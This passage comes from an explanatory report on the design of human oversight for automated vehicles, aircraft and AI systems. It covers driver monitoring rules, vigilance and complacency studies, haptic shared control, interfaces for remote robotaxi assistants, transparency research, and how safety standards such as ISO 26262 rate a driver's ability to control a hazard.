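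UN delegates have noticed the lack of evidence too. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), a web page that reproduces the minutes, records that in January 2026 the Chinese delegate asked whether anyone had shown that earlier versions of the regulation were safe enough, and the Norwegian delegate raised a similar question. The chair of the group drafting the amendments replied that each new version added uses and was not meant to fix safety deficiencies in the previous one. The working party's chair said it would welcome safety data from all delegations, and the delegates approved the draft at the same session. Governments adopted it in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

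The new rules strengthen driver monitoring but also let the car do more. According to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, a car may now overtake without asking the driver, and drivers can take their hands off the wheel on motorways. ETSC also complains that the European Union has no central agency to monitor crashes involving these systems. Without one, European regulators will find it difficult to answer the Chinese delegate's question.

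### Drivers who watched the road and still crashed

In the introduction to Regulation 171, UNECE acknowledges that driver monitoring cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement". A driver may be looking at the road while thinking about something else, or may see an obstacle clearly and expect the car to deal with it. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues studied the second problem on a test track near Gothenburg.

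The research, mostly by Volvo Cars staff, covered three experiments with 106 drivers. In the two most relevant experiments, 76 people supervised a Volvo XC90 as it followed another car for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. The automation seemed highly reliable, though a safety driver in the back seat helped simulate it. The researchers had told participants to supervise continuously and given them examples of things the car couldn't handle, including objects in the lane. If participants kept looking away, the car reminded them to watch the road. Then the car in front swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary dummy car or a garbage bag, and the Volvo didn't brake or give a warning.

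The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) still hit the object while looking at it. The 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 39%.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used video to time the reactions of the same 76 drivers. The object first came into view over a crest, about 11 seconds ahead. The lead car then hid it until it was about three seconds, or 60 metres, away. At 70 km/h, a driver braking hard on a dry road needs about 24 metres to stop, so drivers had almost two seconds to react after the lead car moved aside. Those who crashed were generally later at every stage, from their first sign of surprise to steering and braking, and some never touched the wheel.

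Thirty of the drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel, and the car reminded them if they let go, but this made no difference to how they responded. Only drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation crashed, and 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. However, the researchers asked about trust after the event, when a driver who had just hit something had good reason to say they had relied on the car. The answers therefore may not show how much each driver trusted the car beforehand.

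A test track may also make people too relaxed. There was no other traffic, a professional sat in the back, and hitting a garbage bag does little harm. But drivers hit the dummy car about as often as the bag, so the bag's harmless appearance does not explain the crashes.

A long record of a driver's gaze may still help to identify drivers at risk. Pipkorn and colleagues summarise a further analysis of the same drivers, which found that 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the previous half-hour. But a camera can't establish that a driver who is looking ahead at a particular moment will act.

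### Steering together

Actively steering might help, although holding the wheel didn't help those drivers. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator study in which partial automation reached its limit in a bend and all 32 drivers entered the oncoming lane. They had to move their hands to the wheel before steering, and their steering reactions took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds. A driver who was already steering would avoid some of that delay.

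In haptic shared control, the driver keeps steering and feels the machine's intentions as a force on the wheel. Many times a second, a computer works out the steering angle it would choose and compares it with the actual angle. A motor then turns the wheel with a torque of

torque = k × (machine's angle − actual angle)

where k sets how firmly the machine insists. If k is 0.5 newton-metres per degree, the machine wants 6 degrees and the wheel is at 2, the driver feels a pull of 2 newton-metres. They can let the wheel turn or hold it where it is. The wheel moves, the car responds, and the computer calculates again. The driver must always be able to win this contest, and under Regulation 171 overriding the steering may take no more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag.

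Mark Mulder, David Abbink and Erwin Boer (2012) tested haptic guidance on bends in a simulator with 42 drivers. The guidance kept drivers steering, and it cut their largest deviation from the intended path by 11% and the number of steering reversals by 16% compared with driving by hand. Full automation cut the largest deviation by 35% but left the driver with nothing to do.

If drivers come to rely on the force, they may steer worse when it fails. In 2015 Sebastiaan Petermeijer and colleagues gave 32 drivers several kinds of guidance and then switched it off without warning. Drivers steered worse for a short time after losing continuous guidance, but not after losing guidance that acted only when they drifted half a metre from the lane centre. However, they had kept to the lane less precisely with this second kind while it was working. A designer who expects the guidance to fail often might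 accept the less precise version.

Both experiments were mainly about steering accuracy, so they do not show that a driver with haptic guidance would notice a stationary car sooner than one whose car steers itself. There is reason to expect this, because the driver has to keep using what they see. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports that people in a simulator began to avoid hazards significantly later with hands-off automation than when driving manually. To test this, someone should repeat the Gothenburg experiment with a haptic steering wheel.

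### Automation that gives work back

Adaptive automation changes the division of work according to how the person is doing. In the 1990s Alan Pope and colleagues at NASA used electrodes on the scalp to calculate an index of engagement:

engagement = beta / (alpha + theta)

Beta, alpha and theta are the strengths of three brain rhythms. Beta tends to rise when people are alert, and alpha and theta when they are relaxed or drowsy. The task was to keep a marker on target, which either the person or a computer could do. Every few seconds, the program used the three strengths to recalculate an index of the person's engagement. It gave the task to the person if engagement was falling and back to the computer if it was rising.

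Handing a task back to the operator on a simple timetable can have a similar effect to using electrodes, which few drivers would wear to work. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy (1996) used the flight simulation from their earlier research on complacency, with three 30-minute sessions. Everyone missed many of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. In the middle of the second session, one group had to monitor the engine gauges by hand for 10 minutes. After the automation took over again, this group detected significantly more of its failures than people whose gauges had stayed automated. A third group also improved, although only those who had been performing poorly had to take the task back. The method is therefore attractive for long, quiet jobs such as monitoring an aircraft in cruise, where the crew can choose a safe time for the change.

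Cars are harder, because the moment when a driver most needs something to do may also be the worst time to hand them the steering. *Adaptive automation*, a study that used eye tracking, distinguishes two arrangements. In "forced manual driving", the car drives until it detects that the person is distracted, then makes them take over. Car makers do roughly this when they switch off a feature because the driver is ignoring it. In "backup automation", the person drives, and the machine steps in if they look away. Both use the same camera. If it fails to detect distraction, a driver with backup automation gets no help, whereas in forced manual driving the automation continues without a supervisor.

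### Test signals

Adaptive automation changes who does the work, whereas airport managers add artificial threats for screeners to find. Software pastes an image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag. After the screener reports a threat or clears the bag, a message reveals that the threat was artificial, and the screener examines the bag again without it. Each test also adds to a record of how many threats that screener finds.

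Rare targets are easy to miss. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had volunteers search simulated bags for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the bags did. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, made people miss fewer targets in the long stretches of rare ones that followed.

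If one bag in 10,000 holds a real threat, the detection rates in the earlier table suggest that adding an artificial threat to every hundredth bag would raise the share of threats caught from 6% to 49%. It would also cause about 12 false alarms in every 10,000 harmless bags, each leading to a search and a delayed passenger.

This only works if the fakes look real. If pasted images have slightly odd edges, screeners may learn to find the edges and become no better at finding guns. Screeners must also treat every threat as genuine until the message appears, because otherwise someone who sees a real gun may assume it is another test.

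Remote assistance could use the same method. A robotaxi company could mix recorded scenes, including some of stopped school buses, into the queue and compare each agent's answers with the correct ones. One test for every 50 real requests would add 2% to the workload if tests took about as long as real requests. The method is much less suitable for drivers and safety drivers, because showing a fake pedestrian on the windscreen could cause a crash.

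### Breaks and something to do

The oldest remedy for the vigilance decrement is to take regular breaks from watching. When Mackworth's participants alternated half-hours of watching the clock with half-hours of rest, their detection stayed near the level of the first half-hour. Under the rules at European airports, a screener facing an uninterrupted flow of bags normally looks at X-ray images for at most 20 minutes and then does something else for at least 10.

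Rotating operators is inexpensive and makes sense wherever people search a steady stream of images. It does less to prevent complacency, and a shorter shift would not have stopped the Uber driver from starting a television show. Each new operator also starts without knowing what has been happening. The plant operators Bainbridge described solved this problem by arriving early.

Giving people an active task avoids that problem. Japanese railway workers point at a signal or gauge and say its state aloud before they act on it. In 1994 Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute tested this in a laboratory and found that errors in a simple task fell from 2.38 per 100 actions to 0.38. The method makes people look at the right thing and commit to an interpretation. But the participants already knew when and what to check. Pointing at a green signal doesn't help anyone notice a hazard that has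 no signal, and with enough repetition the gesture can become automatic too.

A better task would require the person to predict what the machine will do. A safety driver might say which way the car will go round a parked lorry, and notice when it does something else. That would directly test the driver's expectations, which caused the trouble in Gothenburg. It would also be tiring, so it probably suits short test drives better than a commute.

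### Oversight as a job

People who oversee AI often only check its outputs, with nothing to steer and no emergency to handle. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) treated such oversight as a problem of work design in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. Work design is the branch of psychology that studies how a job's content and organisation affect the people doing it. They used the SMART model, in which good work is stimulating, gives a sense of mastery, allows autonomy, connects people with others (the "relational" part) and makes tolerable demands.

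Four workshops each brought together three people with experience of grading in computer science or psychology. An AI system had graded 82 student answers, and the participants had 20 minutes to check the grades, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading every answer themselves, which they later called inefficient and frustrating. Afterwards, the participants discussed what they needed and designed interfaces on paper.

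Several groups left out the button for accepting each grade because it tempted them to check every answer. They wanted to sort the answers and look first at doubtful ones, such as those where the AI was least confident or where a student had only just failed. One group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing funny answers with other graders, and another wanted a penguin that danced when a student did well.

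Faas and colleagues turned these ideas into 12 points for designers to consider, and acknowledge that the points can conflict. For example, a friendly, humanlike AI may make the work less lonely but also make the overseer less willing to criticise the AI. The workshops did not measure how many grading errors people found, so they cannot show that any of the designs would improve oversight.

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) then studied a real job for three months. Eight tutors on a university statistics course reviewed anonymous conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. After six weeks, the tutors described the work as repetitive, and most did not know whether their comments had any effect.

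In week 9 the researchers introduced six changes:

- a filter for choosing which conversations to review;
- a way to save conversations for later;
- an inbox with feedback on the tutors' own comments;
- a page for sharing conversations with other tutors;
- messages to students;
- a revision of the assistant's instructions, based on what the tutors had said.

The results were mixed. Tutors liked the filter, which let them pick more interesting conversations, and the sharing page gave them what one called "a sense of community". Ratings of mastery rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other. But all but one rated the work as no more connected to other people than before, or less. Tutors still found the work repetitive and wondered whether their comments mattered, which was reasonable because the researchers had used the comments to change the assistant only once.

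The tutors also disagreed about how the assistant should behave and noticed that they were giving it contradictory comments. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can solve this, because someone in charge has to decide what counts as a good answer. Someone must likewise decide the correct answer to a test signal before anyone can score a response to it.

Eight people are too few for statistical tests, and they used the new interface for only about three weeks near the end of term, when they were busy with their own courses. The study introduced all six changes at once and had no comparison group. It is useful evidence about what makes oversight dull. Like the workshops, though, it did not measure whether tutors caught more of the assistant's mistakes, and enjoying the work more would not necessarily help them do so.

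### Repair the role, or remove it?

Victor and colleagues conclude that designers can either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver must lead and share control. There is also some good evidence that passive monitoring can be repaired. Reminders kept the Gothenburg drivers' eyes on the road, 10 minutes of manual work improved the detection of failures, and rest halted the vigilance decrement. A camera would also have exposed the Uber driver's habits long before the crash. These measures are inexpensive compared with building a car that needs no supervision.

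The main weakness of this position is that each measure fixes a different problem. Cameras help with drivers who look away, and rest helps with drivers who are tired. Neither helps when an alert driver watches a stationary car and waits for the automation to brake. More than a quarter of the drivers in Gothenburg hit the obstacle while looking at it, despite instructions, reminders and, in some cases, having their hands on the wheel. If even a small fraction of ordinary drivers did the same, a manufacturer could not rely on the driver as a safeguard.

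*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* argues that people should consider what a supervising driver could have done before assigning blame, since minds wander during monotonous tasks even when people try to pay attention. ETSC objects on similar grounds to the new UN rules, under which the driver stays fully responsible while the car does more of the driving. Norway's delegate worried that the rules bring these cars too close to automated driving.

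Backup automation leaves the driver in charge and gives the monitoring to the machine, which doesn't get bored. Automatic emergency braking already works this way. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS (2017) found that cars with a collision warning and automatic braking were involved in 50% fewer crashes in which they ran into the vehicle ahead. In 2024, a sister organisation of IIHS reported little evidence of a similar benefit from partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars. These comparisons are not experiments, and the two technologies do different jobs, but the results favour having the machine watch the person over having the person watch the machine. UN members have also approved, by 35 votes to none, a regulation on systems that warn drivers after prolonged distraction (GlobalAutoRegs, *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, 2026).

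The other way to remove the role is to let the machine act as its own fallback, as at SAE's Level 4. A person may still answer questions, but doesn't have to notice a failure unprompted and correct it within seconds. This works only if the machine is good enough, and a company that declares it ready too early removes a weak safeguard without replacing it.

The choice of design should depend mostly on how much time the person has to act. A tutor reviewing last week's conversations can take a break, ask a colleague or return to a difficult case, so better tools and a better-designed job may be enough. A car owner who has two seconds to react to an obstacle that the car has not detected cannot do any of this, and designers should avoid creating that role. Safety drivers are harder to plan for, because a company needs them when it doesn't know whether the car can drive safely. It can at least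 add other protection, such as a second person in the car, a camera that someone checks, short shifts, low speeds at first, and emergency braking that stays switched on.

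## Which designs help a person to understand, adapt and recover?

The Gothenburg drivers who hit an obstacle while looking at it were paying attention, but they were wrong about what the car would do. Attention only helps a person who also understands the situation and has a useful way to act. The pilots and controllers interviewed for the NASA study managed disturbances by anticipating, monitoring, responding and learning. Designers can turn each of these abilities into a requirement for the machine.

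Suppose a robotaxi has stopped behind a delivery van on a narrow two-way street and must cross into the oncoming lane to pass. It sends a remote assistant a camera image and the message "Lane blocked. Pass?", with yes and no buttons.

Dobbe lists Leveson's four conditions for any controller, which help explain why this prompt is poor. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. A human controller also needs a model of the automation. Here the assistant doesn't know whether the company would rather clear the queue or wait for certainty. They have two buttons and one picture, and they can't tell what the car will do after a "yes".

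| Ability | Design requirement | Bare prompt | Better prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | Show margins and trends | A still picture | The length of clear road the car needs, the length it can see, and how the queue behind it is growing |
| Monitor | Show what the machine perceives, intends and cannot handle | Nothing beyond the question | The planned path, the objects detected, and the reason for asking: "cannot tell whether the van is about to move" |
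| Respond | Offer partial and reversible actions, with enough time and authority | Yes or no | Wait, edge forward and look again, follow a path that the assistant draws, or back up |
| Learn | Feed everyday adaptations into design and training | A log of the answer | A log of the answer, what the assistant saw, their reason and what happened next |

### Anticipate: show the margin

Suppose the robotaxi would spend 8 seconds in the oncoming lane, covering 40 metres at 5 metres per second. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 111 metres in that time, so the robotaxi needs about 150 metres of clear road. The van and a bend limit its view to 120 metres, which is about 30 metres too short even though the street may look empty in the picture.

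An assistant can't work this out from a photograph, and a line of figures would be slow to read. Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out in 1992, offers a better way to present it. Designers work out the physical limits and relationships that govern a task, then draw them so that people see them directly. On the assistant's screen, one bar along the oncoming lane could show how much road the car needs, and a second bar how much it can see. The car should not go if the first bar is longer.

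The approach's main attraction is that these relationships still hold in situations nobody planned for. The bars would work for a lorry, a cyclist or a loose shopping trolley, although a slower object needs a shorter bar. In a 2002 review, Vicente concluded that ecological displays improved performance over current industrial designs when people had to solve problems, which is a narrower claim than a general improvement. The display also depends on its sensors, and a precise-looking bar based on a wrong distance could mislead the assistant more than a blurred picture would.

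### Monitor: show what the machine sees and intends

Johnson and Bradshaw, who criticised levels of automation, ask designers to check three properties of a human-machine team. Observability means each party can see the other's relevant state. Predictability means each can tell what the other is about to do. Directability means each can influence what the other does.

These properties apply in both directions. The assistant must be able to see the car's planned path, and the car must be able to interpret the assistant's answer. A "yes" to "Lane blocked. Pass?" could mean that the lane is blocked or that the car may pass. The question about the school bus in Austin was clearer, but the assistant could not tell from its wording alone that the car would drive on after a "no". The NTSB has not reported what else the assistant's screen showed.

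Amy Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State University, made similar demands in a 2026 talk reported by Aerospace America (2026). She wants automation to announce what it is doing, detect when it is near its limits, ask for help, and explain its strategy in terms a busy pilot can grasp. Detecting its limits is the hardest demand to meet, because a machine that misperceives the road may assign high confidence to its mistake.

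#### Do explanations help?

Researchers call a display transparent if it shows what a machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments published up to early 2021. The results generally favoured transparency when people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it with the power to step in. Only two experiments found a higher workload. In one, people looked at the displays for longer, and in the other, they had more text to read.

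The evidence is weaker than that trend suggests. Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other non-specialists, and samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. None of the experiments tested Johnson and Bradshaw's model, so its three properties are a sensible checklist that still needs experimental support.

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports mixed results from three experiments with crews of licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator. In the first two, the operators performed better when displays showed what small pieces of automation, such as controllers and interlocks, were doing. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays, and the benefit disappeared. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, operators with these dedicated displays detected fewer deviations in the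 plant and made fewer checks. The displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant.

A more recent experiment separated explanations from recommendations. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) asked 142 students to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. For half the missions, a system recommended a vehicle, and it was right 82.5% of the time. Some students also saw how the system had scored each vehicle.

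Students chose correctly on 85% of missions without a recommendation and 89% with one. Students and the system together did better than either alone. Students who saw the scores as well as a recommendation reached 91%. The scores made no detectable difference when there was no recommendation. But the effect of the scores did not differ significantly between the two conditions, so it is too early to conclude that explanations like these only work alongside a recommendation.

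The scores also made correct decisions slower, at 17.8 seconds on average compared with 14.2 seconds without them. Students who saw the most detailed version trusted the system more than those who saw a simpler one, but were no better at judging whether its information was accurate. A designer who measured only trust would have counted the added detail as a success. Recommendations made students slightly worse at spotting inaccurate information, with 93% of their judgements correct compared with 94% without recommendations.

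Other studies suggest which explanations are worth adding:

- In Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, 126 people tried to work out which of six simulated ships was following or hunting theirs. An aid that highlighted the likeliest ship improved accuracy, but a written reason for the choice added little.
- Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found that people used an aid better if they learned beforehand which facts it took into account. Showing its confidence in each recommendation did not help.
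- *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also found no benefit from confidence estimates, though a fuller display of the machine's reasoning improved accuracy and reduced workload.
- Letting people choose how much to see made them no more accurate than a fixed setting, according to Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*.

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, a more transparent display helped people to accept good advice and to decide faster, but they rejected bad advice no more often. This matters for safety because companies employ remote assistants largely to catch bad plans. A company should therefore test a new display with bad plans and count how many the assistants stop.

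For the blocked lane, this evidence favours showing a drawn path and a short statement of the car's uncertainty on the same screen as the camera view. A paragraph of reasoning or a figure such as "87% confident" would probably give the operator more to read without improving their answer.

### Respond: give the person something useful to do

Leveson recommends incremental control, in which a controller carries out a critical action in small steps. Each step produces feedback that tests the controller's process model before a mistake can do much damage. In the better prompt, the assistant can choose "edge forward and look again":

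1. The robotaxi moves up to the corner of the van at walking pace, staying in its own lane.
2. It stops and sends a new picture. From here it can see 180 metres, which turns a shortfall of 30 metres into a margin of 30 metres.
3. The assistant checks whether the van is still parked. If its brake lights have gone out and it is pulling away, the robotaxi waits.
4. The assistant approves the path, and the car checks the oncoming lane again immediately before it moves out.

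The last check is essential because an approval goes out of date quickly. An oncoming car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres a second. If the assistant answers 5 seconds after the picture was taken, a car that was just out of view could be 70 metres closer, which is more than twice the margin. An approval should therefore cover one path for a few seconds and lapse if the scene changes.

Some actions cannot be safely stopped partway. A car that has pulled out beside the van would be in more danger if it stopped there than if it carried on. The car and the assistant should both have to agree before the manoeuvre starts, and either should be able to stop it until the car is beside the van. After that, a stop command must make the car finish passing or go back, whichever is safer. The car is better placed to choose, because the assistant's view of the road is already out of date.

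Designers have several options between a yes-or-no button and remote driving. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) built three ways to guide a vehicle past road works (planning a path, guiding its trajectory or setting waypoints) and tested them with 23 people who handled up to four requests at once. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) describes a touchscreen for sending high-level commands, which 14 experienced remote operators evaluated. In the process that experts described for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), the assistant confirms the final trajectory, watches the car carry it out and can intervene if something goes wrong. This takes longer than pressing "yes", so a company using this process needs more assistants for the same number of requests.

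People also benefit from some control over when they take on a task. USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, compared more and less transparent displays and different ways of handing over tasks. Voluntary handovers helped people rely on the automation appropriately and reduced unnecessary checking, while transparency alone did not increase trust. Situation awareness was best with voluntary handovers and the less transparent display. A remote assistant could have a similar choice if the prompt showed how long the car can safely wait and what it will do if nobody answers.

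### Learn: use what people already do

If assistants draw the same path around the same loading bay forty times in a month, the company could teach the cars that path, ask the city to move the bay, or route cars down another street. Reviewers could not learn any of this from a log that recorded only forty instances of "yes". The log needs to include what the assistant saw and a brief reason for the choice, or reviewers may turn a shortcut that worked by luck into a rule.

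Similarly, Barshi recommends that after a mishap, investigators find comparable events that went well and ask what people did differently. A company investigating a wrong answer about a school bus could look for cases in which an assistant asked for another view and got the answer right. It could then include that extra view in the prompt.

The school bus cases also show why a company has to examine the whole exchange between car and assistant. Waymo told the American road safety regulator on 10 December 2025 that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles for a software update, about a month before the wrong answer in Austin. If that answer explains the January case, changes to the car's driving software alone would not have prevented it. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that another Waymo passed a stopped school bus on 25 March, though that case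 may have had nothing to do with an assistant.

#### Training for surprise

Designers cannot foresee every problem, so operators also need practice with unexpected events. Ordinary emergency training may provide little of it. Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams gave 18 Boeing 747 pilots emergencies in a simulator. The pilots responded well when the emergencies appeared as they do in training. Their responses were less appropriate and varied much more when the same emergencies appeared unexpectedly, because their skill depended partly on the familiar presentation.

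One remedy is to make training less predictable. *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman, van Oorschot and van Paassen, 2018) describes a group of 10 pilots who practised control problems in an unpredictable and varied way, on an aircraft model largely unfamiliar to them. PsyPost (2018) reports that in a later surprise they used throttle and airspeed more effectively than pilots whose training had been more predictable. The group was small, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but varying the scenarios costs little when an airline already has the simulator.

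Another remedy is to teach people a routine for moments of surprise. In *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots* (2020), Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues taught 12 airline pilots a routine called COOL: calm down, observe, outline the problem and lead with a plan. Another 12 flew the same practice flights but did not learn the routine. All 24 then flew a simulated light aircraft alone through four surprises, such as cargo sliding towards the tail as the aircraft lifted off.

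The pilots who had learned COOL made significantly better decisions, but their immediate responses were significantly worse. They sometimes started the routine at the wrong moment, although their instructors had stressed that flying the aircraft came first. EASA, the European aviation safety agency, also reports that a technique for managing startle made pilots better at collecting information after an unexpected event. But collecting information takes time, and a pilot whose aircraft is pitching up has to push the nose down first. Such a routine suits a remote assistant whose car is safely parked much better than a driver who has two seconds to brake.

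### Three warnings from NASA

Barshi gives three warnings to designers who see people mainly as a source of error. The warnings come from a presentation and summarise an argument, so they need testing against actual cases.

Protection against human error can take away a person's power to intervene. In November 2014, two sensors froze on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 as it climbed out of Bilbao. Their false readings suggested an approaching stall, so the flight computers pushed the nose down. The crew could not fully cancel the command by pulling back on the sidestick. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before they stabilised it, and they later switched off part of the air data system to remove the protection. On Air France 447, by contrast, the crew stalled an aircraft that had lost this kind of protection. Designers therefore have equally good reason to include the protection and to give crews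 a quick, obvious way to turn it off.

The second warning is that a machine built to replace people may omit functions that nobody recorded. After a bird strike, human pilots warn the crew behind them over the radio. An autonomous aircraft could deal perfectly with the strike but never give that warning, and its own data would show no failure. Before removing an operator, a company should therefore watch what the operator does on ordinary days and decide who or what will do each of those things.

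The third is that giving a safety pilot no job except a rare rescue makes failure likely. The vigilance studies and the Tempe crash largely support this. Pritchett adds that the arrangement is unfair. Under American rules, a pilot in command can delegate authority to automation but remains responsible for the safety of the flight. A designer who leaves someone responsible should give them the information and controls to meet that responsibility.

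### When the machine should act alone

Some hazards develop too quickly for a person to understand and respond to them. In Santa Monica, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked by itself but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. Drivers take an average of 2.7 seconds to begin a takeover, and at 17 mph a car covers about 20 metres in that time. Even a perfect display would not have let the remote assistant brake in time. The assistant was still useful after the collision. According to the NTSB, they called the emergency number and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

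Automatic braking has measurable benefits in rear-end crashes, which Cicchino studied first, and in crashes with pedestrians. In a 2022 study, she linked automatic braking for pedestrians with a reduction of about a quarter in pedestrian crashes. She found no evidence of a benefit on dark roads without street lighting, so drivers can't rely on it to avoid every pedestrian.

In 2014, the US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. The system continually compares an escape path with a map of the terrain. If the path is about to run too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and gives control back to the pilot. It acts later than an alert pilot normally would, so it rarely interferes, and the pilot can override it. By 2019 it had been credited with saving at least seven pilots. Like the count of pilots' interventions,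 that count can include people who would have recovered by themselves. In one recorded case, however, the pilot had passed out in a hard turn, and no improvement to the cockpit displays could have helped.

The evidence for safe stops is much weaker. When an automated vehicle can't continue safely, it is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually by slowing down, pulling over and stopping with its hazard lights on. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of cases where this caused trouble. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach. In 2026, a robotaxi reportedly blocked an ambulance near a fatal shooting in Austin until first responders moved the car.

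The worst case on Tandon and colleagues' list involved a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. A human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked and stopped on top of her. The robotaxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Staying where it was would have been safer, but its software had misidentified the collision. The cases show that the right place to stop depends on what is happening around the car, which a person at the scene often understands better. Tandon and colleagues did not count the stops that prevented harm, so we cannot tell from their cases whether safe stops do more good than harm overall.

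### A rule for choosing

A designer can first ask whether a slow but competent person would have time to notice, understand and act before the harm occurs. If not, the machine has to act alone. If so, the choice between person and machine depends on how good the person's information is and how much harm a wrong override would do.

Let *P* be the share of overrides in which the person is right and the machine is wrong. Let *A* be the harm from a wrong override, and *B* the harm from letting the machine have its way when it is wrong. Overriding causes an average harm of (1 − *P*) × *A*, and not overriding causes *P* × *B*. Letting people override therefore reduces harm if

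*P* > *A* / (*A* + *B*)

For example, suppose the robotaxi proposes to wait behind the van, and the assistant can overrule it and send it past. If wrongly passing does 10 times as much harm as waiting needlessly, at least 91% of overrides must be right for overriding to do less harm than waiting.

This is hard to achieve. Suppose that the car is right to wait in 950 of 1,000 such cases, and that the assistant judges 95% of cases correctly, whether or not the car is right. The assistant will overrule the car correctly about 48 times and wrongly about 48 times, so only half of its overrides will be right. For 91% of its overrides to be right, it would have to judge about 99.5% of cases correctly.

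Incremental control is an easier solution. If the assistant can only tell the car to edge forward and look again, a mistake might do half as much harm as a needless wait. The threshold then falls to 33%, which the same assistant easily meets. Better displays raise *P*, while small, reversible steps reduce *A* without requiring anyone's judgement to improve.

| Situation | Time for a person | Who has the better information | Sensible design |
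|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps in front of a moving car | Almost none | Usually the car, if its sensors detect the pedestrian | Automatic braking that a driver can strengthen but not cancel by accident |
| A fighter dives towards the ground | A few seconds, if the pilot is conscious | The aircraft, from its map and flight path | Late automatic recovery, with a deliberate override |
| Faulty sensors trigger a protection at high altitude | Often minutes | The crew, who can compare instruments | A quick way to switch the protection off |
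| A robotaxi waits behind a van | Tens of seconds or more | The car for distances, the assistant for what the van is doing | Small steps that the car checks and the assistant approves |
| A stopped robotaxi blocks an ambulance | Little, because a patient is waiting | The ambulance crew | A simple way for the crew to move the car slowly, without waiting in a queue for an agent |

Design partly determines how much time a person has to act. A lower speed, an earlier request for help or a better place to stop can give them time to solve a problem that would otherwise be an emergency.

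## How much can a safety case rely on people?

Designers can give a person enough time, clear information and a useful way to act, but they still have to convince a regulator that the person will succeed. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) points out that companies that partly automate work such as driving or clinical diagnosis have often counted on human oversight as a central protection. A safety case that relies on this protection needs some estimate of how often it works. Car makers, nuclear engineers and aircraft manufacturers make that estimate in very different ways.

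### Controllability in cars

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), usually known as ISO 26262, is the main standard for hazards that arise when a car's electronics malfunction. For each hazardous event, analysts rate how severe the harm could be, how often drivers are in situations where it could occur, and how well people could avert it. The last rating, called controllability, has four classes.

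| Class | Share of average drivers, or others involved, who can avoid harm | One of ISO's examples |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Practically everyone | The radio suddenly gets louder, and the driver stays on course |
| C1 | More than 99% | The steering is blocked as the car pulls away, and the driver brakes |
| C2 | 90% to 99% | The car loses power while cornering hard, and the driver holds the line |
| C3 | Less than 90% | The brakes fail, and the driver has to steer round obstacles |

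Together, the three ratings determine how rigorously engineers must develop the electronics, on a scale from A to D. A fault that could kill someone in a situation that drivers meet on almost every trip requires the strictest level, D, if its controllability is C3, but only level C if it is C2 and level B if it is C1. A company that overrates drivers' ability to control a fault may therefore also build less dependable electronics.

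ISO assumes that the driver is rested, licensed and law-abiding, though analysts must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as following too closely. ISO relies much less on a driver who has stopped following events. One of its examples of C3 is a highly automated function "where driver is not in the loop", and it expects that driver not to try to stay on course.

The Gothenburg experiments suggest that a hazard can warrant a C3 rating even when drivers are watching the road, since 28% of them hit the obstacle. However, the car had reached a design limit without malfunctioning, and hazards of that kind fall under a companion standard, ISO 21448, rather than ISO 26262.

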